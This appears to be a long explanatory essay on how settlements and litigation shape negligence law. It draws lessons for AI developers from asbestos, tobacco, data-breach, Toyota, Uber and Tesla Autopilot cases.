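A defendant facing no other suits would pay at most $3.5 million to settle. The user wants at least $4.5 million, so that defendant would go to trial. The repeat defendant will pay up to $8.5 million, so it settles, and no court examines the missing dosage check.

If the developer's chance of losing were only 10 percent, by the same calculation it would expect to gain $3.5 million from a trial and would pay nothing to avoid one. A one-off defendant with the same chance of losing would still pay up to $1.5 million to settle. OpenAI is one developer that has fought a case to judgment, winning a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters.

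In general, let F be the future cost of a loss and G the future saving from a win. Using the earlier symbols, with no cost of settling, the most that the defendant will pay is

Pd × (J + F) − (1 − Pd) × G + Cd

The table gives this maximum for a one-off defendant and for two repeat defendants. A loss costs each of the repeat defendants another $40 million, but a win saves one of them $10 million and the other $40 million.

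| Chance of losing | One-off defendant | Repeat defendant, win saves $10 million | Repeat defendant, win saves $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.5 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| 30% | $3.5 million | $8.5 million | Nothing |
| 45% | $5 million | $17.5 million | $1 million |

If the user insists on $4.5 million, the one-off defendant settles only in the bottom row. The defendant for which a win saves $10 million also settles in the 30 percent row. The defendant for which a win saves $40 million always goes to trial, even with an almost even chance of losing. Fear of precedent can therefore lead a company to settle more cases or fewer, depending on how much a win would discourage other claimants.

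The user may benefit from the developer's other concerns. At a 30 percent chance of losing, she could settle for as much as $8.5 million, well over the $5 million she expects from a jury on average. Later claimants are worse off, because they have to negotiate without a ruling.

These figures assume that nobody else learns about the payment. If news of it would attract claims costing another $5 million, the most the developer could offer would fall from $8.5 million to $3.5 million, and the case would go to trial. The developer would therefore pay up to $5 million for a reliable promise of secrecy. A company that cannot keep its payments secret may do better with a reputation for refusing to settle.

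### Whether bad rules return to court

In the 1970s several economists were more hopeful about litigation and asked whether the law might become efficient without any help from judges. In accident cases, an efficient rule minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions, which is close to the standard set by Learned Hand's formula.

*Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin 1982) restates a model Rubin published in 1977. Suppose courts had excused AI developers from making the dosage check, which costs $100,000 a year and prevents $300,000 of expected harm. An organization representing all future users would want more than $100,000 a year to leave the rule unchallenged, and the developer would not pay that much to keep it. The two sides could settle if the rule were efficient, but under this one they could not, so the rule would return to court until a judge changed it.

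George Priest, who later co-authored the selection theory, proposed a simpler mechanism in the same year. Inefficient rules cause more costly accidents, and larger sums at stake lead to more trials, so judges get more chances to overturn inefficient rules than efficient ones. This mechanism works even if the parties have no interest in future cases.

Rubin's model does require such an interest, which makes it much less reassuring about AI developers. If both sides expect to be in court again, the law should move toward efficiency. If neither does, nobody has a reason to challenge the rule. If only one side does, precedents come to favor that side whether or not the result is efficient. In Rubin's example, both parties to a pollution dispute early in the nineteenth century were usually landowners, and an injured neighbor could easily get a remedy. By the end of the century, an industrial firm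 with a lasting interest in polluting often faced a single victim, and the law had shifted in the firm's favor. Car insurers are more evenly matched, since a company that insures the injured driver in one crash may insure the careless driver in the next.

A user who has recovered from an overdose has little interest in the next user's claim, while the developer has a lasting interest in all such claims. But the user's lawyer may have a lasting interest too, because a lawyer with many similar clients is a repeat player even if each client sues only once. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998) cites Jack Hirshleifer's argument that the law comes to favor whichever side can organize more easily. It also cites Rubin's work with Martin Bailey, which concluded that plaintiffs' lawyers had shaped modern tort law.

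By then Rubin accepted that these models had failed to explain why judge-made law would be efficient. William Landes and Richard Posner had pointed out that an unsuccessful challenge can strengthen a bad rule, which makes the next challenge less attractive. In a later model by Miceli (2008), the rules that survive depend on which cases people litigate, judges' biases and how closely judges follow precedent. Those rules need not be efficient.

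Hadfield (2006), in *The Quality of Law*, returns to an objection she first made in 1992. Existing rules influence what people do, and therefore which disputes arise and what judges can learn from them. For example, if courts required a dosage check, some developers might remove medical advice from their products instead. Judges would then never hear whether the check would have been worth its cost to those developers. Even judges who wanted to find the efficient rule would see a biased sample of disputes, and selective settlement would bias it further.

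In Hadfield's model, judges learn from the evidence and arguments that litigants pay to produce. Courts cannot adapt a rule until enough of this material has accumulated over many cases, and litigants will not pay for evidence that costs more than the sum in dispute. A company that settles the first suits in a new field therefore keeps the facts of those suits from judges and also slows the accumulation that courts need to adapt the rule.

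Barzel (2000), in *Dispute and Its Resolution*, agrees that judges see a biased sample but considers this selection useful, at least in contract law. The parties to a contract try to prevent disputes in advance, and one clear ruling on a remaining uncertainty can make similar lawsuits unnecessary. His argument depends on the parties being able to negotiate terms before anything goes wrong, and the men who installed asbestos insulation had made no such bargain with its manufacturers.

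### Johns-Manville's 1933 settlement

Doctors knew asbestos dust was dangerous long before courts held manufacturers liable. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon after doctors published X-ray evidence of disease in 1918. In 1927 a foreman at a Massachusetts asbestos plant filed the first official American workers' compensation claim for an asbestos disease. In January 1928 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran an editorial about asbestosis, scarring of the lungs.

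In 1933 Johns-Manville settled with eleven workers who had sued it in New Jersey for failing to provide ventilation and safety equipment. The podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* puts the total at $30,000, or about $2,700 per worker. The terms were confidential, and the workers' lawyer had to agree never to file another asbestos case.

The condition on the lawyer is what Galanter's theory would predict. None of the eleven workers was likely to sue again, but their lawyer had learned how to bring these cases and could have brought many more. Johns-Manville was paying to remove a potential repeat player from the other side. An AI developer could not openly copy this term today, because the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to offer or accept such a restriction in a settlement.

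The settlement helped to hide what Johns-Manville knew and that it was paying claims, although any doctor could read about asbestosis itself. Later lawsuits made the company's knowledge public. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986), lawyers read the jury written answers in which the company admitted that by the early 1930s it had known of the link between asbestos and asbestosis in mining, milling and manufacturing workers. The admission covered people who had breathed high levels of nearly pure raw asbestos over long periods, so the company could still argue that it had not known about the danger to people who worked with finished products.

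In 1977, plaintiffs' lawyers obtained letters from the 1930s between Johns-Manville's chief lawyer and the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, another asbestos company. The two men agreed that asbestosis should receive as little publicity as possible.

### *Borel* and the suits that followed

The ruling that changed asbestos law came four years before those letters emerged. Clarence Borel had installed insulation in Texas since 1936, and in 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis. He sued the insulation manufacturers rather than the contractors who had employed him, and died before the trial. His lawyer, Ward Stephenson, had already lost a similar case for another insulation worker, Claude Tomplait, but unlike the lawyer in New Jersey, he was free to try again.

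Four of the manufacturers settled with Borel before trial for a total of about $21,000. The others went to trial and lost, and the jury set total damages at about $79,000. A court can still rule if one defendant settles and others refuse, which matters for AI suits that name both a developer and its business partners.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the federal appeals court for Texas upheld a judgment against asbestos manufacturers. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to keep up with scientific research, test their products and warn of dangers they could have discovered. They owed that warning to the workers who handled the insulation as well as to the contractors who bought it, so that the workers could decide whether to accept the risk.

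These duties come close to a standard of care, and a court could adapt all of them to a company that develops AI models. Borel's family, though, won under strict product liability rather than negligence. The jury found several manufacturers negligent but found Borel negligent as well, and Texas law at the time barred a negligent plaintiff from recovering on a negligence claim. Strict liability did not have that bar.

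*Borel* was also a federal court's reading of Texas law, so it did not bind the courts of Texas or any other state. But lawyers and judges across the country relied on it. *Johns Manville*, by the Lanier Law Firm, which represents asbestos plaintiffs, calls it the first lawsuit to hold defendants liable for asbestos exposure and says it set off a barrage of suits. By 1981, more than 25,000 people had filed 12,000 suits against 260 firms (Multinational Monitor, 1981).

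Many of those suits also settled, but on very different terms. Multinational Monitor describes one family that was to receive $1.4 million: $650,000 from the companies that first sold a product called Limpet, $650,000 from one American distributor and $100,000 from another.

Adjusted for inflation, the family's $1.4 million was more than seventy times what each New Jersey worker got in 1933. The injuries may have differed, but plaintiffs could now also cite a judgment against a manufacturer.

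Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 with more than 17,000 suits pending. Under its reorganization plan, a trust took over the claims. The Lanier Law Firm reports that the trust started with $2.5 billion and expected at least 83,000 claims.

Asbestos suits kept arriving, which also let courts revise their rules quickly. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's highest court held asbestos companies liable for failing to warn even of dangers nobody could have known about at the time. According to a history from the New Jersey Courts, critics thought this went too far, and the court moderated its position in cases from 1983, 1984 and 1986.

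### Why it took forty years

Settlement is only one of several explanations for the gap between 1933 and 1973, and probably not the main one. The eleven New Jersey workers were suing their own employer, so a judgment would have concerned an employer's duty to provide safe working conditions. That question soon lost most of its importance because many states extended workers' compensation to dust diseases during the 1930s. Workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault but generally bars them from suing their employers. Borel avoided this bar by suing manufacturers he had never worked for.

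Asbestos diseases also take decades to develop. Many people who breathed asbestos dust in shipyards during the Second World War became ill only in the 1960s, when Irving Selikoff's studies of insulation workers drew wide attention to the danger. By then it was often hard to prove whose product a worker had used, and in some states the time limit for suing had run out before the first symptoms appeared.

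Older tort rules were also an obstacle. A worker like Borel who sued a manufacturer in 1940 would have had to prove negligence, and any carelessness of his own could have defeated the claim. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its influential rule on strict product liability in 1965. Texas adopted the rule in 1967, and Borel's family would have lost without it.

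The 1933 settlement bound only one lawyer, and others remained free to sue. It probably delayed the disclosure of evidence more than the development of legal doctrine. A public trial might have shown what Johns-Manville knew while millions of workers could still have avoided exposure. In *Borel*, published medical research was enough to show that the danger was foreseeable, without any secret documents. The company's private knowledge mattered more for punitive damages, which New Jersey's highest court upheld in *Fischer*.

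Chatbot cases face fewer of the obstacles that slowed asbestos litigation. Workers' compensation does not prevent consumers from suing, and the alleged injuries appear within months rather than decades. If courts take forty years to develop doctrine on AI developers, settlement will account for more of the delay than it did for asbestos.

### The cigarette companies' refusal to settle

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, soon after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer. The companies contested every claim and refused to settle. For four decades, no smoker collected any money from them.

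The tobacco companies' position resembled the last column of the table. Tens of millions of Americans smoked, so a single payment could have attracted an enormous number of claims, and each win for the companies discouraged lawyers from taking the next case. Those lawyers were usually paid only a share of any winnings and had to cover a case's costs until it ended. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a memo, which a federal judge quoted in *Haines v. Liggett Group* (1993), that the company won by making the other side spend all of its money.

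This strategy produced rulings, some of them unfavorable to the industry. In *Green v. American Tobacco*, a jury found in 1960 that cigarettes had caused a Florida man's lung cancer but that the company could not have known of the danger. Florida's highest court ruled in 1963 that the company could be liable anyway. A second jury then decided for the company, and that verdict survived on appeal, so the company paid no damages.

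The American Law Institute's 1965 rule later helped Borel's family, but a comment to the rule also helped the tobacco companies by stating that good tobacco was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking could be harmful. Juries also tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke. Decades of unexplained defense verdicts gave very little guidance on what a careful cigarette company should have done.

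The first damages award against a cigarette maker came in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. In 1988 a New Jersey jury found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, but it assigned 80 percent of the responsibility to Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer. Under state law, that defeated the warning claim. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because of promises Liggett had made about its cigarettes in advertising, but an appeals court later overturned the award.

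The Supreme Court held in 1992 that a 1969 federal law on cigarette labels blocked claims that companies should have included further warnings in their later advertising, but it allowed claims for fraud and broken promises. The family gave up the suit that year because continuing would have cost too much. The nine years of litigation produced a binding precedent on when federal law overrides state tort claims, but almost no guidance on reasonable care.

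### Documents, states and the 1998 settlement

The companies' position weakened in 1994, when thousands of pages of internal Brown & Williamson documents reached journalists and researchers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the company, had copied them. In one document, from 1963, the company's chief lawyer described nicotine as addictive. Shortly before the leak, the heads of the largest cigarette companies had told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

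The same year, Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers who relied on public health insurance, and other states followed. The companies could not argue that a state had chosen to smoke, and they could not easily exhaust its money. The American Bankruptcy Institute observes that the industry had mostly faced one plaintiff at a time until then, because large class actions had rarely succeeded. Each state's suit combined the costs of many thousands of smokers, and the states had a lasting interest in the outcome, so the two sides were much closer to the balance that Rubin's model requires.

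Liggett, the smallest of the major tobacco companies, departed from the others by settling with several states in 1996 and with many more in 1997. In 1997 it also agreed to hand over documents and acknowledge that smoking is addictive. Liggett had only a few percent of the market, so it had less to gain than its larger rivals from protecting the industry's record.

The larger companies then settled with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota. The Minnesota case settled after more than three months of trial, just before it was due to go to the jury. In November 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay the other 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising and publish millions of pages of documents. Settling with nearly every state at once left few similar plaintiffs for the payment to encourage, which removed the old reason for refusing. The companies could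 also recover much of the cost by raising prices.

No jury had decided any of the states' claims, so the agreement set rules for the companies that signed it without establishing what tort law required of them. But it made public the kind of evidence a confidential settlement would have kept hidden, and it left individual smokers free to sue.

Courts made more law in the cases that continued. In 2006, after a long trial without a jury, a federal judge ruled that the major tobacco companies had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public, and she described their conduct in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. That ruling concerned fraud, not negligence. The same year, in *Engle v. Liggett Group*, Florida's highest court broke up a class action but allowed its former members to rely on the jury's general findings, including that the companies had been negligent. The jury had not specified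 which of the companies' actions fell below the standard of care, but thousands of smokers and their families used its findings in their own suits.

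## Data breaches: reasonable security defined mostly by settlements

For more than twenty years, companies that store personal data have worked under rules that came mostly from settlements, as the rules in the 1998 tobacco agreement did. When hackers steal records, the people affected often sue the company that held the data, but these suits almost never reach a jury. Even so, a lawyer can tell a company quite a lot about what "reasonable security" requires. Data breach cases are closer to AI cases than asbestos or cigarette cases are, because the product is software and a third party often does the immediate harm.

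### Which breaches lead to suits and settlements

Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti examined the dockets of more than 230 federal suits from 2000 to 2010 in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014). The odds of a suit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. If a breach with neither had a 4 percent chance of leading to a suit, for example, the chance would be about 13 percent with financial harm alone and less than 1 percent with free monitoring alone. The monitoring itself may not have prevented suits, since companies that offer it may also treat their customers better in other ways.

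Roughly half of the suits settled, compared with about two-thirds of American civil cases. Defendants settled 30 percent more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or when the court had certified a class action. Neither factor measures how well the company had protected the data. In the malpractice studies, doctors rated the care at issue in each claim. Dockets contain no such ratings, so the study could not test whether careless companies paid more than careful ones.

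### Why courts rarely reach the standard of care

A plaintiff in federal court must first establish standing, which requires a concrete injury. People whose Social Security numbers are for sale online may not have lost any money yet. On his TeachPrivacy blog, the law professor Daniel Solove observed that most courts dismiss breach claims for lack of harm. He argued that a company must pay if its dam bursts and floods a town, but often pays nothing if it loses the data of more people than live in any town. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) also cites standing and injury problems as reasons breach notifications give people little legal recourse.

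The Supreme Court made standing harder to establish in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages for the error because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the risk that their reports would be sent was not enough. Federal appeals courts still disagree about when stolen data counts as an injury. A judge who dismisses a suit for lack of standing does not have to decide whether the company's security was adequate.

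The next obstacle is the economic loss rule, which in many states bars negligence claims for purely financial harm. Courts adopted it partly so that one careless act would not make a defendant liable to everyone who lost money as a result. Breach victims seldom suffer physical injury or property damage, so the rule can defeat their claims no matter how poor the company's security was.

Suits that survive usually proceed as class actions and then settle. A judge must approve the settlement, but only has to decide whether its terms are fair to the class. When a federal court in Pennsylvania approved one in 2025, it barred class members from pursuing related claims elsewhere, according to Orrick's *District court grants final approval to class action after data breach* (2025). A class settlement can therefore remove almost every potential plaintiff at once, whereas in early asbestos litigation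 a settlement with one worker left others free to sue.

The settlement terms are public. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes a $20 million settlement that let each person claim up to $5,000 for documented losses or take a flat $85. Other companies can learn from such terms what a breach may cost them, but not which precautions would have been sufficient.

### *Dittman* and the duty to protect data

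The most important state ruling on these questions came from a case that a trial judge had dismissed. Hackers had stolen the names, Social Security numbers and bank details of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital system in Pittsburgh. Criminals used the data to file false tax returns. Barbara Dittman and six colleagues sued UPMC in 2014, alleging that it had not properly encrypted the data or set up adequate firewalls and authentication.

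The trial judge applied the economic loss rule and also refused to recognize a duty of care. One reason was that data security had no generally accepted standards, and that expert testimony and jury findings were not a workable way to develop them. This reasoning is circular, because courts that refuse to hear breach cases until standards exist cannot help create them. The judge also feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and noted that the legislature had required companies only to notify people of a breach. An appeals panel agreed, 2–1.

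In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed both decisions. It applied an existing duty, under which people whose actions create a risk must take reasonable care to protect others from it. UPMC had allegedly created such a risk by requiring employees to provide data and storing it on poorly protected computers connected to the internet. The hackers' crime did not remove the duty, because UPMC should have anticipated that criminals could exploit the alleged weaknesses. The court also held that Pennsylvania's economic loss rule blocks a negligence claim only when the duty comes from a contract. UPMC's duty existed independently of any contract, so the employees could seek compensation for purely financial losses. A Pennsylvanian who lost money because of an AI system could cite the same reasoning.

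According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2019), *Dittman* was the first decision of its kind by a state appellate court. The few other state appellate courts that had considered such a broad duty had rejected it, and federal courts had disagreed about how state courts would rule. The ruling binds only Pennsylvania's courts.

UPMC's early victory made this precedent possible because it let the employees appeal without waiting for a trial. If the trial judge had allowed the claim to proceed, the parties might have settled, leaving only a trial court's opinion.

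The Supreme Court had to accept the employees' allegations as true, and it sent the case back without deciding whether UPMC had been careless. SC Media's *Pittsburgh medical center to pay $2.65M in settlement for 2014 data breach* reports that the parties settled after mediation in 2020. UPMC continued to deny wrongdoing. The case thus produced a binding ruling that Pennsylvania employers must take reasonable care of personal data, without establishing what reasonable care includes.

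Later Pennsylvania suits settled too. WHYY's *Patients at center of data breach case win $65M settlement* describes a suit against Lehigh Valley Health Network after a Russian gang stole medical records and nude photographs of cancer patients from the network. A public sector union agreed to pay up to $2.5 million after a 2024 cyberattack, according to Mealey's *Pennsylvania Judge Gives Final Approval To $2.5M Data Breach Settlement* (2026).

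### The Federal Trade Commission's consent orders

Much of the detail about reasonable security came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It first used this power to enforce the promises companies made in their privacy policies. Later it treated poor security as unfair even if the company had promised nothing.

*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) counted more than 170 privacy complaints by the FTC, including those about data security. Of the 154 it reviewed, all but six had an accompanying settlement. Only one case had produced a judicial opinion.

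The settlements are consent orders, which the FTC publishes. Its staff investigate a company, then draft a complaint describing what the company did wrong and an order setting out what it must do. A company that settles agrees to the order without admitting liability and gives up its right to court review. The FTC usually allows thirty days for public comment before making the order final. Most companies pay nothing at this stage, but more than half of the orders imposed requirements lasting twenty years, often including regular assessments by outside experts.

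Companies have good reasons to settle. Fighting the FTC costs more than many of these settlements, and a loss could set an unfavorable precedent. When Solove and Hartzog wrote, courts also gave considerable weight to the agency's reading of its statute, but the Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024.

A consent order is legally similar to a contract and binds only the company that agreed to it. Solove and Hartzog argue that the orders nevertheless work like common law, the law that judges build up case by case. Privacy lawyers study each new complaint to see what the FTC considers illegal, and each new order to see what it considers good practice. Over time, the agency's general demands became more specific. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, similarly says the FTC preferred a "quasi–common law method" to writing general rules.

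The comparison is imperfect because a judge hears both sides and explains the result, while a consent order follows from one side's allegations. The legal scholar Michael Scott complained that the FTC seemed to choose its data security cases at random and that its orders gave companies little guidance. The FTC's choices were probably less random than he thought. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring a close case.

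The FTC's orders therefore mostly concern plainly inadequate security, not the borderline cases that Priest and Klein expected to reach trial. A company can learn from the orders that leaving default passwords in place breaks the law, but it learns much less about whether it may encrypt only its most sensitive records.

### *Wyndham* and *LabMD*

Two companies refused to settle and forced appeals courts to consider the FTC's approach. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card data from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls. Wyndham replied that the agency had no authority over data security and had never given companies fair notice of what the law required.

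The trial judge let the suit proceed but allowed an immediate appeal. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for the FTC, holding that the statute itself gave sufficient notice because its test is whether a practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles Hand's formula.

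The court agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders did little to clarify the law's specific requirements, since the companies that signed them had admitted nothing and the orders mainly governed their future conduct. It found the FTC's published complaints more useful, because one of them had described failures similar to Wyndham's. Wyndham settled a few months later, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

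The other company was LabMD, a small medical laboratory where an employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer and exposed the personal information of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to establish a reasonable security program. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed, without deciding, that the laboratory's carelessness could be an unfair practice, but it threw out the order because it did not prohibit any specific act. The court thought that no judge could enforce a general command to be reasonable.

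The FTC had put similar language in consent orders for years. Companies that agreed to those orders gave up judicial review, so the problem emerged only when a company refused to settle. Law360's *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* notes that the FTC later changed its orders, partly to address their vagueness. The newer orders require particular measures, such as staff training, access controls and encryption, so the judgment against the agency made many later settlements more informative.

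### How one settlement affects the next

Private settlements can guide later bargaining even though no court has to follow them. In *Law in the Shadow of Bargaining* (2010), which the blog post *Did You Hear About The Settlement Where…?* summarizes, the law professor Ben Depoorter argued that news of settlements spreads widely despite confidentiality clauses, citing channels such as lawyers' conversations, specialized reporters, professional organizations and the press. Unusually generous settlements get the most attention. Plaintiffs' lawyers then use them as minimum demands, and plaintiffs become reluctant to accept less than others received. Depoorter suggests, more tentatively, that judges and juries may also come to treat such sums as normal.

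The two hospital settlements illustrate the risk. UPMC agreed to pay up to $2.65 million for 66,000 people, or about $40 each, while Lehigh Valley agreed to pay $65 million for 134,000 people, or about $485 each. These averages include lawyers' fees. The Lehigh Valley case is far more likely to make the news, and a lawyer may cite it even when the stolen data is much less intimate. Court approval makes both sums public, so a careful negotiator can correct for this bias more easily than in fields where most payments stay secret.

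People may also read a settlement as an admission. In the experiment reported in *Perceptions of Settlement*, lay people tended to attribute responsibility to defendants who settled, whatever their reasons for settling. Rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a settlement to prove fault at trial, but a company may still worry about what its customers will think. Neither the settlement amount nor the apparent admission shows which precaution the company should have taken.

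### Whether security improved

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. The record on data breaches gives this claim some support. Companies can find a list of basic mistakes in the FTC's complaints, and since *Dittman*, employers in Pennsylvania have known they owe a duty of care. It is much harder to find evidence that companies became more secure as a result.

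UPMC improved its systems after the breach, but it began reviewing them promptly after discovering the intrusion, well before the settlement. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* examined a large breach at a major American retailer and found no fall in demand for its products. That casts doubt on the idea that companies improve their security because disclosure drives customers away, though the evidence comes from only one retailer. In a broader 2011 study, Romanosky, Acquisti and Rahul Telang estimated that state disclosure laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. Neither study isolates the effect of lawsuits or settlements.

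The FTC's orders did not always change the companies that agreed to them. Facebook was already under a privacy order when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of its users. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* uses Facebook to illustrate the limits of the FTC's powers, including the difficulty of proving the injury that an unfairness claim requires. The Benton Institute's *The FTC Must Be Empowered to Protect Our Privacy* adds that the agency lacks the resources to administer its orders properly. Penalties could also be small. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, about five hours of its revenue, for violating an earlier order, but Facebook's 2019 penalty was $5 billion.

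Theory also does not establish whether frequent settlements lead companies to take more care or less. Shavell's *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* identifies two opposing effects. The prospect of a settlement encourages more people to sue, so companies face more claims, but each claim costs them less than it would if they could not settle.

The size of the expected settlement also affects how much a company has reason to spend on security. A company with a 5 percent annual chance of a breach that would lead to a $2.65 million settlement has reason to spend up to $132,500 a year on a precaution that would remove the risk. For a $65 million settlement, the limit would be $3.25 million. Regulators' penalties and the cost of repairs would raise both limits. Photographs of patients are more sensitive than tax records, but no court explained how much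 more protection the photographs required.

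## Software in cars: confidential settlements before and after the first verdicts

Car crashes cause physical injuries, so suits over faulty car software avoid the standing and economic loss problems that end many data breach cases. Toyota, Uber and Tesla have settled death claims confidentially, but Toyota and Tesla have also won and lost jury trials, which allows a comparison between the cases they fought and the cases they settled.

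### Toyota's source code

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when her 2005 Toyota Camry failed to slow down. She pulled the parking brake, leaving a long skid mark, but the car hit an embankment. Bookout was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota later recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. In 2011 NASA engineers working for the federal car safety regulator reported finding no electronic cause of sudden acceleration. Bookout and Schwarz's family argued that the software controlling the throttle had failed.

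Their main expert, the software engineer Michael Barr, had spent months with colleagues studying Toyota's source code in a secure room. At the 2013 trial, he explained that the software divided its work among small programs called tasks. A single corrupted bit of memory could stop a task, and one task both set the throttle and ran several of the checks meant to catch faults. If that task stopped, the throttle could stay open, and a driver who was already braking might have to release the brake pedal completely before a backup responded. Barr could not prove that this had happened in Bookout's car, because such a failure would leave no record.

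The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. That finding allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, but the parties settled confidentially first. Toyota had won a similar trial in Los Angeles two weeks earlier, but it did not wait for more verdicts. By December it had agreed to a settlement program for several hundred injury and death suits, and judges paused the next trials.

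*Bookout* set no binding precedent. No appeals court reviewed the evidence, and the jurors did not explain which of the software's faults they based their verdict on. The most useful ruling came in a different suit. In October 2013 James Selna, the federal judge in California who oversaw many of the other cases, allowed a driver's design claim to go to trial even though her experts could not identify the exact software fault. Plaintiffs could use the same reasoning against AI developers, who often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. But the ruling is only persuasive precedent, and the driver's case never reached a jury.

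Barr's testimony has had a more lasting influence than the verdict. The transcripts became public, and software engineers use them as a case study in how not to write code that people's lives depend on.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Within two weeks, Uber had reached a confidential settlement with her husband and daughter, and no court considered whether the company had been careless toward her.

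The public still learned what went wrong, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a detailed report in 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because it made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and the backup driver had been looking at her phone. The board blamed the driver's inattention first, but also Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers.

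Other developers can learn more about specific precautions from an NTSB report than from a jury verdict, although the report does not decide whether a company was negligent. No federal agency investigates deaths linked to chatbots in this way, so the public could learn much less if a chatbot user's family settles early.

### Tesla's first trials

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road, so Tesla can usually blame the driver for a crash. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, every fatal Autopilot crash has involved a distracted driver.

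This defense worked twice in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury rejected the claim of Justine Hsu, whose car had swerved into a median on a city street, where Tesla told drivers not to use Autopilot. In October, a jury in Riverside, California, cleared the company over the death of Micah Lee, who had been drinking. The second jury voted 9–3, the narrowest majority California allows, although Marquette University Law School says the jurors had no trouble reaching their decision.

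In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, whose car had hit a highway barrier. Tesla's defense was weaker than it had been against Hsu. It could still have blamed Huang, who had been playing a game on his phone, but he was using Autopilot on a highway, where Tesla intended it to work, and the NTSB had found that the system steered the car out of its lane toward the barrier.

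### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The next trial, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned two bystanders who were not at fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately. The suit against Tesla began in April 2021.

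In June 2025 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, decided which claims a jury could hear (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Florida treats a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The second test is close to Hand's formula.

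The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it could not handle. Tesla replied that no industry standard required this in 2019. Bloom held that complying with industry standards is only evidence that a product is safe. General Motors already restricted its system to suitable highways, and the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla after a fatal crash in 2016. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have imposed them.

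The second alleged defect was the way the car checked whether its driver was paying attention. It measured force on the steering wheel, which the NTSB had called a poor substitute for measuring attention. McGee had a hand on the wheel while he searched for his phone. In the three months he owned the car, it locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, including once on the day of the crash. He could restore the feature by shifting into park and back into drive.

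On warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision was obvious. Tesla had encouraged people to trust the system, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called it safer than a human driver. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to pay attention but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom considered them instructions rather than warnings. The owner's manual mentioned both. McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat the claim, but a jury could decide that Tesla had made the electronic manual too hard to find.

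Two other claims failed for reasons that also matter to people suing AI developers. The first alleged a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the intended design, but nobody had evidence that McGee's copy of the software differed from Tesla's design. The plaintiffs asked Bloom to let the claim proceed because AI technology was so new, and she refused. She also dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said about its cars.

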